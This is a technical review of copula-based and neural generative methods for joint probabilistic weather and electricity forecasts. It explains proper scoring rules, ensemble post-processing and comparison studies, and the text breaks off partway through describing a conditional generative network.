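# Copula-Based and Direct Generative Methods for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasting

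## Joint forecasts, marginal forecasts and how each is scored

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for an uncertain quantity rather than a single best guess. Many forecasts cover several quantities at once, for example tomorrow's temperature at twenty weather stations or the price of electricity in ten successive quarter-hours. A marginal forecast is the predictive distribution of one of these quantities, and a joint forecast is the predictive distribution of all of them together. Only the joint forecast gives the probability of combinations, such as frost at every station or a price that rises for an hour and then falls sharply.

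Statisticians build joint forecasts in two main ways. Copula-based methods start from separate marginal forecasts and join them with a copula, a function that describes how the quantities depend on one another. Direct generative methods train a model, usually a neural network, to turn random noise and predictors (input variables) into values for all the quantities at once. Much of the work on both comes from weather forecasting, and both have spread to electricity markets.

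### Why marginal forecasts are not enough

Take two stations, each with a 50% chance of frost tonight. The marginal forecasts leave open how often both will freeze. Suppose the two temperatures follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r. The chance of frost at both stations is then

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π),

which is 0.25 when r = 0 and about 0.40 when r = 0.8. The chance of frost at one station or more meanwhile falls from 0.75 to 0.60, since strongly correlated stations also stay mild together. A road authority that owns a single gritting lorry needs the first number, and one that is wondering whether to call in a crew at all needs the second. Neither number follows from the two marginal forecasts.

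Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces the formula to Stieltjes in 1889 and derives it in one line. As r rises, the probability that both temperatures lie below given thresholds grows at a rate equal to the bivariate density at those thresholds. When the chance of frost is 50%, the freezing point is the median of each distribution. The bivariate density there, in standard units, is 1/(2π√(1 − r²)). Integrating this from 0 to r and adding 1/4, the probability for independent stations, gives the formula.

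Dependence also affects sums. Suppose the forecast error at each of 20 wind farms has standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The total error then has variance 20σ²(1 + 19ρ), so its standard deviation is about 4.5σ if the errors are independent and about 14.5σ if ρ = 0.5. A grid operator who assumed independence when sizing the reserve would hold less than a third of what the correlated case requires, even with a perfect marginal forecast for every farm. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) notes that well-calibrated forecasts of power supply and demand can badly understate the risk of a shortfall if the dependence between them is wrong. It also cites aviation, which needs a coherent picture of poor visibility across several locations. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula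 Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) adds flood warnings and winter road maintenance, for which temperature and precipitation matter jointly.

Deciding when to sell is a less obvious case in which the joint distribution matters. In Germany's continuous intraday market, participants trade electricity for a given delivery hour until shortly before delivery, and the price changes throughout. Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, divide the period from three hours to thirty minutes before delivery into ten intervals and consider a seller who must choose one. If all ten prices have the same marginal distribution and always move together, the choice makes no difference. If they are instead independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations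 above the mean, so the seller can gain by waiting. Puć and Janczura (2026), in *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading*, make the more general point that trading decisions depend on how prices evolve and how uncertain they are, as well as on their expected level.

### Sklar's theorem and the PIT

A copula is a joint cumulative distribution function whose marginals are all uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Its importance comes from a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959. Let H be the joint cumulative distribution function of D quantities, with marginal distribution functions F1, ..., FD. Then there exists a copula C such that

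H(z1, ..., zD) = C(F1(z1), ..., FD(zD))

for all real z1, ..., zD. The copula is unique on the range of the marginals, which means that it is unique everywhere if the marginals are continuous. Rainfall shows what can go wrong. A rainfall forecast puts a lump of probability on exactly zero; in one Frankfurt forecast that Schefzik and colleagues plot, the lump is 0.033. The marginal distribution function jumps from 0 to 0.033 and takes no value in between, and there the joint distribution does not determine the copula.

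Conversely, any copula combined with any set of marginals yields a valid joint distribution, so a forecaster can work on the two parts separately. The forecaster samples from this distribution by drawing a vector (u1, ..., uD) from the copula and converting each component into a forecast value with the inverse of its marginal distribution function. The theorem also has a conditional form, in which both the copula and the marginals may change with the predictors.

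The frost example uses the Gaussian copula, C(u, v; r) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); r), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ₂ is its bivariate counterpart with correlation r. Each station has an even chance of frost, so the probability of frost at both is C(1/2, 1/2; r). This holds even if the temperatures themselves are not normally distributed.

The probability integral transform (PIT) value is a marginal forecast's distribution function evaluated at the observed value. If the temperature forecast for a station is normal with mean 2°C and standard deviation 2°C, and the thermometer reads 0°C, the PIT value is Φ(−1), about 0.16. An ideal forecaster with continuous predictive distributions produces PIT values that are uniform between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many of them should be flat. A U-shaped histogram suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump-shaped one that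 they are too wide, and a sloped one that they are biased. When several quantities are forecast, each occasion gives a vector of PIT values, one per quantity, and the copula describes the dependence between them.

### Ensembles, and what their correction discards

Most marginal weather forecasts start from an ensemble. A weather centre runs its forecasting model many times, each time starting from a slightly different estimate of the current atmosphere and varying how the model represents processes too small for its grid. Much of this literature uses data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose ensemble has 50 such runs, called members. Each member is one simulated future covering every place, variable and hour.

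Raw ensembles are biased because their members share the errors of one model. For example, if the model's grid flattens a hill, every run will be too warm for a station on that hill. Raw ensembles also tend to be underdispersed, meaning their members are too close together, because the differences between runs represent only part of the uncertainty. The observation should fall outside the range of a reliable 50-member ensemble in 2 cases out of 51, or about 4% of the time, but it does so more often when the ensemble is underdispersed. *Copula Calibration* (2013) shows the U-shaped histograms that indicate underdispersion for wind forecasts from an eight-member ensemble at the University of Washington. Weather models built on artificial intelligence also need correction because, as Lakatos notes, they too have systematic biases.

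Post-processing corrects such output statistically, using past forecasts and the observations that followed. A standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). For temperature, its forecast is a normal distribution with mean a0 + a1·(ensemble mean) and variance b0 + b1·(ensemble variance). Forecasters estimate the four coefficients from past data, so the formula can shift a biased ensemble and widen one that is too narrow.

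They usually do this separately for each station, variable and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). One reason is that the full output can have too many values for anyone to write down a parametric joint distribution. Schefzik and colleagues count 900 million values for five weather variables on a grid of 500 by 500 boxes, at ten vertical levels and 72 lead times.

Correcting each marginal forecast separately discards the dependence between them. In the raw ensemble, each member's temperatures in Berlin and Hamburg come from the same simulated atmosphere. EMOS replaces the members with two normal distributions, one per city, which do not preserve this pairing. If the two distributions are sampled independently, a warm Berlin is paired with a cold Hamburg as often as with a warm one. Schefzik and colleagues plot the effect for a 24-hour ECMWF forecast of temperature and pressure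 in these two cities. The raw members show a positive association between the two temperatures and negative associations between temperature and pressure. Separate post-processing corrects the errors in each distribution but loses these associations. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) finds that most post-processing methods implicitly assume independence across places, variables or lead times.

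### Calibration, sharpness and proper scores

A forecast is calibrated if it is statistically consistent with what happens, so that events with a forecast probability of 30% occur about 30% of the time. It is sharp if its distribution is concentrated, which depends only on the forecast and not on the observations. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, state the forecaster's aim as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration".

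Their simulation shows that a flat PIT histogram is not enough to identify the best forecaster. In each of 10,000 rounds, they draw a number μ from a standard normal distribution to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then draw an observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters produce flat histograms, as do two others with deliberate faults, although the ideal forecaster is plainly the best of the four.

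Scoring rules can separate them. A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a number to a forecast F and an outcome y. Here, lower is better. The rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, that is, if E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F when the outcome Y follows the distribution G. It is strictly proper if equality holds only for F = G. Under a proper score, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) reviews the rules in common use. Five of them matter for comparing joint forecasts.

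For a single quantity the usual choice is the **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second, half the average distance between two draws, offsets the cost of spread, so that an honestly wide forecast does not lose to an overconfident one. An equivalent formula integrates the squared gap between F and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The score has the units of the quantity, reduces to the absolute error for a single-value forecast, and is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. In the simulation just described, the ideal forecaster has an expected CRPS of 1/√π, about 0.56, against √(2/π), about 0.80, for the climatological one.

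However, no univariate score measures dependence. In the frost example, the CRPS at each station is the same whether the joint forecast has r = 0 or r = 0.8.

The **energy score** (ES) extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing absolute differences with Euclidean distances:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The energy score measures how close the forecast vectors lie to the observed vector, with an allowance for their spread. Forecasters can estimate it from a finite set of samples by replacing the expectations with averages, so they can use it to score ensembles and to train neural networks. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, though researchers disagree about how sensitive it is to errors in the forecast dependence.

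The **variogram score** (VS) concentrates on pairs of components:

VS(F, y) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij ( |y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p )².

Here y_i is the i-th observed component, the w_ij are non-negative weights, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. The score compares the observed difference between two components with the difference the forecast implies. For two temperatures with standard deviation 1 and equal means, a bivariate normal forecast with r = 0 implies an average absolute difference of 1.13, and one with r = 0.8 implies 0.50, so a forecast with the wrong correlation soon scores worse. An equal bias at all stations doesn't change the score, because it cancels out of every difference. The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and a good score is weak evidence of a good forecast unless the marginals have passed a separate test.

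The **Dawid-Sebastiani score** (DSS) uses only the forecast's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ:

DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

Its first term penalises a forecast for being wide, and its second measures how far the outcome lies from the mean, in units that take account of the forecast's variances and correlations. Two forecasts with the same means and covariances receive the same score, however much they differ otherwise. The score also requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which does not exist for a small ensemble in many dimensions. Lakatos, with 50 ensemble members and 129 wind stations, uses a regularised estimate of the inverse instead.

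The **logarithmic score**,

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y),

depends on the forecast density f at the observed point and nowhere else. It is strictly proper, and minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. For a multivariate normal forecast it equals half the Dawid-Sebastiani score plus a constant, a link that *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) also points out. For a joint density built from marginals and a copula, it splits into the sum of the marginal log scores and a separate term, −log c, where c is the copula's density at the vector of PIT values. A forecast that consists only of sample vectors has no density to evaluate, which is why the energy and variogram scores dominate comparisons between copula-based and generative methods.

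A skill score measures the relative improvement in mean score over a reference method. For scores whose best possible value is zero, it is 1 − (mean score of the method)/(mean score of the reference), so 0.05 means 5% better. The Diebold-Mariano test assesses whether the difference between two methods' mean scores could be due to chance. It divides the difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

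### The dispute

Forecasters disagree about how to restore the dependence lost when forecasts are post-processed separately. Flos, François and colleagues (2025), in *COBASE*, describe a two-step approach that adjusts the univariate forecasts first and then reconstructs the dependence with a copula. Chen, Janke and colleagues (2024), in *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, object that the copula step offers no straightforward way to use additional predictors. They instead train one network on the energy score to generate joint samples directly. In the electricity study, Chen and colleagues add that a single model leaves fewer places for errors to pass from one stage to the next. A compromise keeps the separate marginals and the copula but lets the copula change with the predictors, which answers the objection about predictors.

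## The case for two steps: calibrate each forecast, then add a copula

Users of the two-step method put most of their effort into correcting each marginal forecast, a problem with established solutions, and then restore the dependence by rearranging the results. Chen and colleagues, who argue for a different approach, acknowledge that the vast majority of multivariate post-processing methods work this way.

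### Step one: calibrate each forecast

The four EMOS coefficients shift and rescale the ensemble's mean and variance. With a0 = −1, a1 = 1, b0 = 1 and b1 = 1.5, for example, a temperature ensemble with mean 6°C and variance 2 becomes a normal forecast with mean −1 + 6 = 5°C and variance 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. Forecasters pick the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over a training period. Flos and colleagues use the previous 30 days, while Chen and colleagues use eight years. Estimates from a shorter period adapt faster when the season or the weather model changes, but they are less steady.

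The choice of distribution depends on the quantity being forecast. Wind speed cannot be negative, so forecasters cut the normal distribution off at zero and rescale what remains. For rain, they often take a skewed distribution and move all the probability below zero to zero, so that dry weather has a positive probability. In Lakatos's German data, correcting the forecasts with EMOS lowers the mean CRPS by about 13% for wind speed and 12% for temperature.

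Standard EMOS uses only the ensemble's forecast of the target quantity. To add cloud cover or humidity, a forecaster would have to specify by hand how each one affects the mean and the variance. Rasp and Lerch, in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018), let a neural network learn these relations instead. Their distributional regression network (DRN) maps many predictors to the parameters of the forecast distribution, such as μ and σ. In Chen and colleagues' version, the predictors include the ensemble means and standard deviations of many weather variables, along with each station's coordinates and altitude. One network with a single hidden layer serves every station and adapts to local conditions through an embedding, a short vector that it learns for each station. Training minimises the CRPS, as in EMOS.

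In their tests, DRN lowers the mean CRPS from 0.89 to 0.76 for temperature and from 0.62 to 0.58 for wind speed. However, *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) points out that a more complex network needs a larger training set because it has more weights to estimate.

EMOS and DRN each produce a distribution, but most methods for the second step rearrange a list of numbers, so the distribution must first be converted to K values. These are usually the quantiles at the evenly spaced levels 1/(K+1), ..., K/(K+1). For K = 3 and the normal forecast above, they are about 3.7, 5.0 and 6.3°C. The alternative is to use K random draws, which makes the expected CRPS worse. If a forecast is perfectly calibrated, its expected CRPS is ½ E|X − X′|, half the average distance between two draws. When K random draws stand in for the distribution,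 the average also includes each draw's zero distance from itself. This understates the spread and makes the expected score (1 + 1/K) times as large, or 2% worse with 50 draws. Evenly spaced quantiles avoid nearly all of this increase, which matters because many of the methods described below differ by only 1 or 2%.

### Step two: restore the dependence

**Ensemble copula coupling (ECC)** takes its dependence from the raw ensemble:

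1. Take as many values from each calibrated marginal forecast as the raw ensemble has members, and sort them.
2. For each quantity, rank the raw members from lowest to highest, breaking ties at random.
3. Replace each member's raw value with the calibrated value of the same rank.

Suppose a three-member ensemble forecasts 4, 7 and 5 at station A and 10, 12 and 9 at station B. The calibrated values are 3, 6 and 9 at A and 8, 11 and 14 at B.

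| Member | Raw value at A (rank) | Raw value at B (rank) | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1) | 10 (2) | (3, 11) |
| 2 | 7 (3) | 12 (3) | (9, 14) |
| 3 | 5 (2) | 9 (1) | (6, 8) |

Member 1 was the coldest of the three at A and the middle one at B, so it receives the lowest calibrated value at A and the middle one at B. Every value has changed, but the rank correlation between the stations is still 0.5. ECC applies the empirical copula of the raw ensemble, which is the dependence described by its ranks.

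Schefzik and colleagues justify using these ranks on the grounds that weather models solve the equations of atmospheric physics. The models therefore tend to represent the relations between places, times and variables reasonably well, even when the individual values are inaccurate.

The **Schaake shuffle**, which Clark and colleagues published in 2004, takes its ranks from past weather instead:

1. Choose K past dates at random, usually from the same time of year.
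2. For each quantity, rank the values observed on those dates.
3. Take K values from each calibrated marginal forecast and arrange them so that the first sample vector has the ranks of the first date, the second those of the second date, and so on.

If the third of the K dates was the warmest in both Berlin and Hamburg, the third sample vector contains each city's highest calibrated value.

The **Gaussian copula approach (GCA)** replaces the table of ranks with a correlation matrix. Möller and colleagues described it in *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* (2012), and Pinson and Girard proposed the same idea the same year.

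1. Convert each past observation y into a PIT value F(y), using the marginal forecast for that day, and then into a standard normal value Φ⁻¹(F(y)).
2. Estimate the correlation matrix Σ of these values.
3. Draw K vectors from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and correlation matrix Σ.
4. Convert each component Z back into a forecast value, F⁻¹(Φ(Z)), using today's marginal forecasts.

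When the marginal forecast is normal, step 1 gives the forecast error divided by the forecast's standard deviation. GCA therefore measures how forecast errors are related, while the Schaake shuffle measures how the weather values themselves are related. These relationships can differ. Berlin and Hamburg share most warm spells, but when the forecast accounts for a warm spell, the remaining errors may be local and only weakly related.

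### Repairs to the basic methods

ECC can go wrong when calibration widens an ensemble a great deal. Suppose a member's wind speed is 0.2 m/s above the ensemble mean at one hour and 0.2 m/s below it at the next. If calibration triples the spread, a swing of 0.4 m/s becomes one of roughly 1.2 m/s, and the calibrated forecast zigzags in a way that real wind does not. Ben Bouallègue, Heppelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts*, saw this in wind forecasts from the German weather service's 20-member ensemble. Forecast errors in fact tend to persist from one hour to the next, and their remedy, dual ECC, makes use of that:

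1. Run ECC, and record for each member the change from raw to calibrated values at every lead time.
2. Multiply this vector of changes by the square root of the correlation matrix of past forecast errors, which smooths it over time.
3. Add the smoothed changes to the raw member.
4. Run the reordering again with the ranks of these adjusted members.

Dual ECC gives the same result as ECC if past errors are uncorrelated or if calibration shifts all members equally, because the ranks then don't change. At seven stations over three months in 2013, it did at least as well as ECC on everything the team examined.

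The Schaake shuffle has a different weakness: its random dates may have nothing in common with today's weather. A calm high-pressure day and a passing storm relate stations to one another in different ways, and random dates mix them. In *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015), Roman Schefzik proposed to pick dates on which the ensemble forecast resembled today's. A common measure of the difference between two forecasts is

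Δ = √[ (1/D) Σ (m_d − m′_d)² + (1/D) Σ (s_d − s′_d)² ],

where m_d and s_d are today's ensemble mean and standard deviation for quantity d, and m′_d and s′_d are those of the past forecast. The forecaster keeps the K dates with the smallest Δ and uses the ranks of what was observed on them.

The minimum-divergence Schaake shuffle, which Scheuerer and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares past observations with today's calibrated forecasts instead. In its simpler form, it keeps dates on which enough of the observed values lie inside today's prediction intervals. For example, if today's forecast is for a mild day, it excludes past days that were freezing.

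GCA's weakness is the sampling penalty calculated above, because step 3 draws at random. Flos and colleagues found that evenly spaced quantiles had a better CRPS than random draws at every Austrian and Dutch station they studied. Giving the similarity-based Schaake shuffle random marginal values also worsened its energy and variogram scores. Their method, COBASE, fits a copula, draws K vectors from it, and uses only the ranks of these vectors to reorder evenly spaced quantiles. It works with any parametric copula.

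The tests of COBASE covered temperature at three groups of three Austrian stations, and temperature and dew point at six Dutch stations. With a Gaussian copula, COBASE had better energy and variogram scores than GCA in every group. Its results were closer to those of the other methods. It was the best method on the Austrian mountain peaks, but the similarity-based Schaake shuffle did better in the other two Austrian groups. In the Netherlands, COBASE had the best energy score and ECC had the best variogram score. The Schaake shuffles used about four years of data, including dates after the forecast, while COBASE used 30 days.

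| Method | Source of the dependence | Does it change with today's forecast? | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Raw ensemble | Yes | Ensemble size |
| Dual ECC | Raw ensemble and past forecast errors | Yes | Ensemble size |
| Schaake shuffle | Observations on random past dates | No | Up to the number of dates |
| Similarity-based and minimum-divergence Schaake shuffles | Observations on selected past dates | Yes, through the choice of dates | Up to the number of suitable dates |
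| GCA, COBASE | Copula fitted to past PIT values | No | Any |

### Advantages and limits

Reordering an ensemble's values does not change the marginal forecasts. ECC with evenly spaced quantiles gives each station the same 50 values in a different order, so the CRPS and PIT histogram at that station stay the same. A weather service can therefore add dependence without affecting the calibration of its temperature forecasts.

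Forecasters can also replace and test each part separately. When Chen and colleagues kept ECC but changed the marginals from EMOS to DRN, the energy score for temperature at ten stations improved from 3.37 to 2.91. If a joint forecast does badly, forecasters can use PIT histograms to check whether the marginals are the cause before they examine the copula.

The second step needs little computing or data. ECC only sorts numbers, and it needs no past data beyond what calibration has already used. In Schefzik and colleagues' example, which has 900 million values, ECC sorts 50 numbers 900 million times, and these sorts can run in parallel. A full correlation matrix for the same problem would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ entries. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues add that ECC works anywhere the weather model produces output, including places without a history of observations, which GCA and the Schaake shuffle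 need.

ECC is simple, but it yields only as many samples as the ensemble has members, and the Austrian ensemble had 17. If a damaging combination of values has a probability of 1%, 17 independent samples will contain no example of it about 84% of the time.

ECC also inherits every error in the ensemble's ranks. Two stations in the same grid box of the weather model receive almost the same raw forecast from each member, so the members rank in nearly the same order at both. ECC then makes the calibrated temperatures rise and fall together, even if a ridge separates the stations. A member that is consistently too warm ranks high everywhere, which also creates dependence that the weather doesn't have. If most members forecast no rain, they tie, and ECC breaks the ties at random.

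Methods based on past dates avoid these faults but need suitable historical data. The similarity-based version requires an archive of forecasts from the same system. Flos and colleagues could not have used it for the ensemble that Austria began running operationally in 2023, because too few past forecasts from that ensemble were available.

### The comparisons of 2020 and 2023

Each source of ranks has a plausible rationale, so researchers began to compare them. In *Simulation-based comparison of multivariate ensemble post-processing methods*, Lerch, Baran and colleagues (2020) simulated weather with a known dependence structure. They ran each simulation 100 times, each time with a 50-member ensemble, 500 training cases and 1,000 test cases.

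In the simplest setting, five quantities follow a multivariate normal distribution in which neighbours have correlation ρ0, next-but-one neighbours ρ0², and so on. The ensemble has the same structure but its own correlation ρ, a bias and the wrong variance. The simulations covered 300 combinations of these settings. ECC and the Schaake shuffle scored about equally when ρ = ρ0. The Schaake shuffle's advantage grew with the gap between ρ and ρ0, because it uses past observations, which contain the true correlation regardless of the ensemble's errors. GCA did relatively better on the variogram score than on the energy score, which is consistent with its good correlations and noisy marginals. A second setting, with heavy tails and a rain-like point mass at zero, gave broadly similar results.

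The results changed in a third setting, where the correlations varied over time. The Schaake shuffle's random past dates mixed periods of strong and weak dependence, while the ensemble still followed the changes, so ECC did better unless the ensemble's correlation was badly wrong. Dual ECC sometimes helped when the ensemble was too narrow and its correlation too low, but made forecasts worse in other cases. Lerch and colleagues found no method that was best throughout and advised forecasters to try the Schaake shuffle and ECC first.

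Lakatos, Lerch, Hemri and Baran then turned to real forecasts. Their 2023 study, *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, covers January 2002 to March 2014 and uses 4,160 stations around the world for temperature, 4,388 for wind speed and 2,917 for rain. It examines dependence over time, so each joint forecast contains ten values for a single station, one for each day from one to ten days ahead.

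Here the simple form of ECC, with evenly spaced quantiles, was very hard to beat. For temperature, it had a better energy score than every version of the Schaake shuffle. For wind speed and rain, the leading methods were nearly level. Dual ECC and the two refined Schaake shuffles never improved significantly on simple ECC. The authors note that the Schaake shuffle was clearly ahead of ECC in an earlier study of sea-surface temperature, but that study concerned dependence across space. The simulations suggest that ECC does well where the ensemble has the dependence about right and that past observations do well where it does not, which could explain both results.

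EMOS-Q, a baseline in both studies, joins the sorted quantiles in order, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. In the worked example this would give (3, 8), (6, 11) and (9, 14), which is perfect dependence, although Lerch and colleagues describe the method as assuming independence. The global comparison acknowledges that the method creates positive dependence, but keeps it for consistency with the earlier work.

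This probably explains an odd result in the simulations. When the true correlation was high and the ensemble's was low, EMOS-Q sometimes had a better energy score than ECC. Lerch and colleagues conclude that assuming independence can be better than using a poor ensemble. But independence would be even further from the true correlation than the ensemble was, and perfect dependence would be closer. The large margins by which the copula methods usually beat EMOS-Q therefore do not measure their gain over independence.

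### Score-optimized copula coupling

All these methods take their ranks from somewhere: an ensemble, an archive or a fitted copula. In October 2026 Lakatos proposed to search directly for the ranks that would have produced the best scores in the past. Score-optimized copula coupling (SOCC) works on a dependence template with one row per station and one column per sample vector:

1. Start with the ranks of 50 past observations, as in the Schaake shuffle.
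2. Pick a station at random, and swap two of its 50 ranks.
3. Reorder the forecasts for all training days according to the new template, and calculate the loss.
4. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat until 50,000 swaps have been tried.

No search could be exhaustive. With 50 ranks at each of 129 stations, the number of possible templates has more than 8,300 digits. The loss is

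L(R) = α · ES(R)/ES(R₀) + (1 − α) · VS(R)/VS(R₀),

where ES(R) and VS(R) are the mean energy and variogram scores of template R over the training days, R₀ is the starting template, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Dividing by the starting values puts the two scores on the same scale. Since a swap leaves each station's set of values unchanged, only the dependence can alter the loss.

Lakatos tests three versions. SOCC-EMOS optimises the template on calibrated EMOS quantiles from a month or two of training data. SOCC-RAW uses raw ensemble forecasts from the whole archive. SOCC-Combined adds to the loss two small penalties for uneven multivariate rank histograms. Such a histogram shows how often the observation falls at each rank among the samples, after each vector is reduced to a single number such as the average rank of its components, and it should be flat. Each version has a static form,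 which uses one template for every later forecast, and a warm-start form, which adjusts the template daily with 50 or 100 further swaps based on the latest 30 or 60 days.

The data are 48-hour-ahead ECMWF forecasts for Germany, at 129 stations for wind speed and 69 for temperature. The test period runs from 2 April to 31 December 2016. The benchmarks are ECC with quantiles and with random draws, dual ECC, the three Schaake shuffles, GCA and COBASE. The minimum-divergence Schaake shuffle was the strongest of these for both variables, another difference from the global comparison. Every version of SOCC beat it significantly on both main scores, by 1.08 to 2.02% on the energy score and 5.45 to 7.97% on the variogram score.

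Lakatos tuned the benchmarks' settings on the test period itself, which favours them, but SOCC has an advantage too because it minimises the same two scores used to compare the methods.

A third study joined wind speed and temperature at 24 stations in a single template with 48 rows. The benchmarks used separate templates for dependence between stations and between the two variables. For dependence between stations, SOCC-EMOS with daily updates improved on the minimum-divergence shuffle by 3.98% in energy score and 3.69% in variogram score. That shuffle was no longer the strongest benchmark, and the gain over the best one on each score was about 3.3%. For dependence between wind speed and temperature, the largest gains over the shuffle were 1.16% and 1.06%. SOCC-RAW did less well in this study and sometimes scored worse than the benchmarks.

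Other diagnostics gave mixed results. For temperature, no version was significantly better than the minimum-divergence shuffle on the regularised Dawid-Sebastiani score, and all three static versions were significantly worse. SOCC-Combined did better on this score for wind speed and in the joint study. No method had the flattest histogram for every type of rank. The penalties in SOCC-Combined made the average-rank histogram for wind speed about 43% less uneven than with SOCC-EMOS, but made some of the other histograms worse.

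For wind speed, Lakatos also compared optimised SOCC-EMOS templates with templates whose ranks she had shuffled independently at each station, which removes all dependence. Over 20 repetitions, the optimised templates were better by 1.11% on the energy score and 7.60% on the variogram score. Static SOCC-EMOS beat the best benchmark, the minimum-divergence shuffle, by 7.82% on the variogram score. Templates with no dependence therefore did about as well as that benchmark on this score, which raises a question about where the gains come from.

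Some of SOCC's gain may come from compensating for errors that step one leaves in the marginals. The study fits one set of EMOS coefficients for all stations, which leaves local biases uncorrected. Biases that vary from station to station increase the typical difference between forecast and observed contrasts. A template with larger differences between stations can then get a better variogram score, even if the weather at those stations is closely related.

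The method needs little computing time. On a desktop processor, the initial optimisation took from less than a second to just under six minutes, and each daily update took less than a tenth of a second. However, the search accepts only improvements, so it can get stuck at a template that is far from the best even though no single swap improves it. A static template also cannot follow changes in the weather, and the daily updates follow them only after they have happened.

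Lakatos did not compare SOCC with a generative model. Lakatos's data come from Chen and colleagues, who used them to test their own network, the conditional generative model (CGM). But Chen and colleagues worked with groups of 5, 10 or 20 stations and a different form of the variogram score, so the published figures do not show which method is better.

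## The case for generating joint forecasts directly

Chen and colleagues object to the copula step mainly because it leaves out predictors such as cloud cover and humidity. They expect these predictors, which had already improved the marginal forecasts, to improve forecasts of dependence as well. This is plausible. A valley station and a nearby hilltop station may warm and cool together on windy, overcast nights, but on clear, still nights cold air collects in the valley and the two temperatures diverge. Cloud cover and wind should therefore help to forecast how strongly the temperatures are related, as well as the temperatures themselves.

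A forecaster who trains a single network with the energy score as its only loss does not have to choose a normal or truncated normal distribution for each marginal, or a Gaussian copula to join them. The number of samples also no longer depends on the size of an ensemble or archive, because the network produces another sample from each new draw of noise. A combination of values with a probability of 1% should appear about five times in 500 samples.

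Going from 50 samples to several hundred improved the usual scores of Chen and colleagues' network only slightly, by up to about 1.5% for the median energy and variogram scores. The sampling penalty for random draws is the same for the energy score as for the CRPS, 2% with 50 draws and 0.2% with 500. This drop in the penalty could explain the whole gain in energy score. More samples represent the network's learned distribution more precisely, but they don't make that distribution more accurate.

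### Implicit generative models

An implicit generative model is a function

y = g(x, z),

where x contains the predictors, z is a vector of random noise, usually standard normal, and y is a vector with one value for each quantity. To make a joint forecast, the forecaster holds x fixed and draws z many times. Each draw gives one sample vector. The model is implicit because it defines a distribution only through its samples, without a formula for the density.

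A linear example with two outputs shows where the dependence comes from:

y1 = z1,
y2 = a·z1 + b·z2,

where z1 and z2 are independent standard normal variables. Both outputs contain z1. The variance of y2 is a² + b², the covariance of the outputs is a, and their correlation is a/√(a² + b²). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, both outputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, as in the frost example. They are independent if a = 0 and perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, if b = 0. The outputs have a copula, as any joint distribution does, but nobody had to specify it.

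The values of a and b can also depend on the weather. If they are 0.8 and 0.6 on overcast nights but 0.28 and 0.96 on clear ones, the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.28 while both marginal distributions stay the same. A neural network replaces these linear formulas with nonlinear functions of the noise and the predictors, so it can also produce skewed distributions and forms of dependence that a correlation does not describe.

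Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a distribution, requires the density at each observation. In the linear example with b ≠ 0, the density is easy to calculate because only one noise vector produces each pair (y1, y2). For a general network, calculating it requires finding every noise vector that produces the observed y and adding up their contributions, which is impractical.

If the noise has fewer components than the output, the forecast distribution has no density. With b = 0, all samples in the example lie on the line y2 = a·y1, and an observation slightly off the line has a likelihood of zero. Chen and colleagues turn ten noise values into forecasts for up to 20 stations. With 20 stations, the samples for a given day lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions in a 20-dimensional space. The energy score avoids this problem because it uses only distances between vectors, which change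 smoothly as the samples move.

### How the CGM works

Chen and colleagues' network, the CGM, builds each joint forecast from a mean component and a noise component:

1. **Mean module.** At each station, multiply the ensemble means of the weather variables by learned weights and add a constant. The result is the same for every sample.
2. **Noise.** Draw ten independent standard normal values, z1, ..., z10.
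3. **Noise encoder.** Feed the ensemble standard deviations of all variables at all stations into a network that outputs ten positive numbers, δ1, ..., δ10. Multiply each noise value by its δ. This lets the forecast widen when the ensemble members disagree.
4. **Noise decoder.** Feed the scaled noise into a network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, together with all the ensemble means and standard deviations, the stations' coordinates and altitudes, and the time of year. The output is one deviation for each station.
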